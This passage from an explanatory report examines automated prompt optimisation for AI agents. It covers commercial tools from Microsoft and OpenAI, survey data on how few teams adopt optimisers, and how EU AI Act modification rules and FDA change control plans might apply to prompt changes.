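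Monitoring is useful even without automatic optimisation. Elastic, a search and security software company, runs 14 agents in its security operations and found some using up to 19 model calls for work that needed eight. Staff examined traces, revised the instructions, tested them in a test environment and cut the number of calls to between seven and nine. They now repeat the measurements on a schedule to catch new waste.

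Elastic recommends only two to four test conversations per agent for diagnosing such problems. That can be enough to find repeated searches, but not to show that answers are still correct. An agent that gets 10% of alerts wrong would make no errors in four conversations about two-thirds of the time.

### What the commercial tools offer

Microsoft announced Agent Optimizer in June 2026. Its August documentation, *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026), still advised against using the preview for production workloads. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), the optimiser was still in preview in November, although the feature that finds recurring problems had become generally available.

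Microsoft's Agent Optimizer can generate tests from an agent's existing instructions. *Introducing Agent Optimizer in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) shows a suite of 15 tasks generated this way. If the developer left a rule out of the instructions, the generated tests may omit it too. Fifteen tasks are also too few for a reliable comparison. A new version that fixed five of them and broke none would still miss the usual 5% significance level on a two-sided exact test.

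In its June documentation, Microsoft scores prompts from 0 to 1 and calls gains below 0.03 noise and gains of 0.03 to 0.10 worth deploying. No fixed threshold can suit every dataset. For example, if the change in score varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average change over 15 tasks has a standard error of about 0.05. The documentation also describes scoring the original and the candidates on one shared dataset, so the winner's score is likely to be too high. In its sample results, the recommended candidate raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowers the pass rate from 83% to 80%, a drop that a developer who looked only at the recommendation would miss.

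OpenAI plans to shut down its comparable tool, the version of its prompt optimiser that learned from datasets, on 30 November 2026 (OpenAI, *Prompt optimizer*). That version used human ratings, written critiques and automatic grades, and required at least three rows of data. Daniel Vaughan (2026), a developer who blogs about OpenAI's tools, reports that prompts stored on OpenAI's platform will stop working on the same day. He says OpenAI's reason is that prompts belong in a project's code, where teams can review changes and keep old versions.

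OpenAI still publishes tutorials for building such loops. *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* turns traces and feedback into reusable tests and passes the proposed changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Self-Evolving Agents* automates the loop for an agent that drafts regulatory documents for drug companies. An unnoticed change could have serious consequences in that field, so a developer who adapts the tutorial should add an approval step before each release.

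Other vendors offer parts of the same process. *Systematic Prompt Optimization for OpenAI Agents with GEPA*, from MLflow, an open-source project that Databricks started, describes tuning several prompts together in agents built outside DSPy, with a registry that keeps each prompt's versions. In July 2026, IBM released a preview of an assistant that evaluates and optimises agents. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Vertex AI Prompt Optimizer among the closed commercial tools. DSPy can save a compiled program's prompts to a file, but the developer has to set up approval and gradual release.

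### How many teams use optimisers

*Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% of surveyed deployed agents used any automated optimisation, including simple prompt tuning with a model's help. The figure comes from a survey by Pan and colleagues, which doesn't support the claim that the 9% includes such tuning. In that survey, 9% of agents used a prompt optimiser such as DSPy, another 45% had prompts that people drafted with a model's help, and a further 34% had fixed prompts written entirely by hand.

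The 9% represents about five of 53 agents, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 20%. Pan and colleagues collected the answers between July and October 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. The survey also predates Agent Optimizer. Their interviews also suggest low uptake, since only one of 20 teams had explored automated optimisation.

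The studies explain the low figure differently. Nie and colleagues blame hidden choices in setting up the optimiser, such as how much of each trace it receives. In their experiments, the better choice often depended on the task. Programs that learned from longer stretches of play did better than those that learned from single steps on four of eight Atari games, and worse on the other four. Zehle and colleagues point to unmaintained research code, and note that a team must restructure its application to use DSPy's optimisers.

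A simpler explanation may be that most teams have no test set to optimise against. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of the teams they interviewed evaluated their agents without a set of test tasks and expected outputs, relying instead on user feedback and live comparisons. Victor Dibia, a Microsoft researcher who worked on Agent Optimizer, argues in the abstract for a December QCon AI talk, *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026), that whether teams adopt optimisation depends more on how easily they can create evaluations and how long they wait for results than on how sophisticated the algorithm is. If so, a team that builds a good test set will have done much of the work that both optimisation and safe release require.

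### Prompt changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applications. A pipeline that answers trivia questions wouldn't normally count as high-risk. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider has to complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. Under the same paragraph, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

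The Act doesn't mention prompt optimisation in these provisions, and no published decision seems to have applied them to it. The number of changed words is a poor guide to whether a modification is substantial. Rewording one instruction in a job-screening pipeline may not affect its compliance, but a rewrite that is only a sentence longer could do so if it raises the average score but makes the pipeline reject more applicants from one group.

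It is also unclear whether an optimised pipeline "continues to learn" when its model weights stay fixed. Recital 128, part of the Act's introductory explanation, describes learning systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. A pipeline that rewrites its prompts using live traffic seems to fit that description. A pipeline that changes only when an engineer releases a new version looks more like ordinary software maintenance, although its provider could still have planned those releases in the initial assessment.

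A provider could specify in advance which prompts an optimiser may change, which tools and purposes must stay the same, and which tests each new version must pass, even though it can't list every sentence the optimiser might write. It is untested whether regulators would accept such limits as a description of pre-determined changes.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It doesn't require a person to approve each new prompt, and an approval step alone wouldn't satisfy it. If an update changes which applicants the pipeline tends to misjudge, the recruiters who oversee it need to know.

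These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before they are made. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed a device's manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one. A change outside the plan may need its own submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

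The FDA's guidance on AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan for modifying a device have three parts, which describe the intended modifications, set out how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The modifications should be specific enough to verify, and the device must keep its intended use.

A plan for a pipeline that summarises patient records could allow the maker to optimise the summary prompt again whenever the model changes. It could specify the source of the test data, the minimum accuracy and the largest acceptable drop in accuracy for any group of patients. It would also need a rule for what happens when a version fails, since repeated attempts on the same test set would make a pass weaker evidence.

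The guidance deals mainly with machine-learning models and their retraining, so applying it to prompts is an inference. Prompt optimisation fits the part about testing better than the part about describing modifications, because the maker knows the procedure but not the text it will produce. The FDA might accept limits on performance and scope in place of a description of the text, or it might want narrower limits on the wording.

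The two legal systems also differ in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorising it. Under the EU Act, the provider of a recruitment system normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the system may go on the market without any outside body having examined the provider's planned changes.
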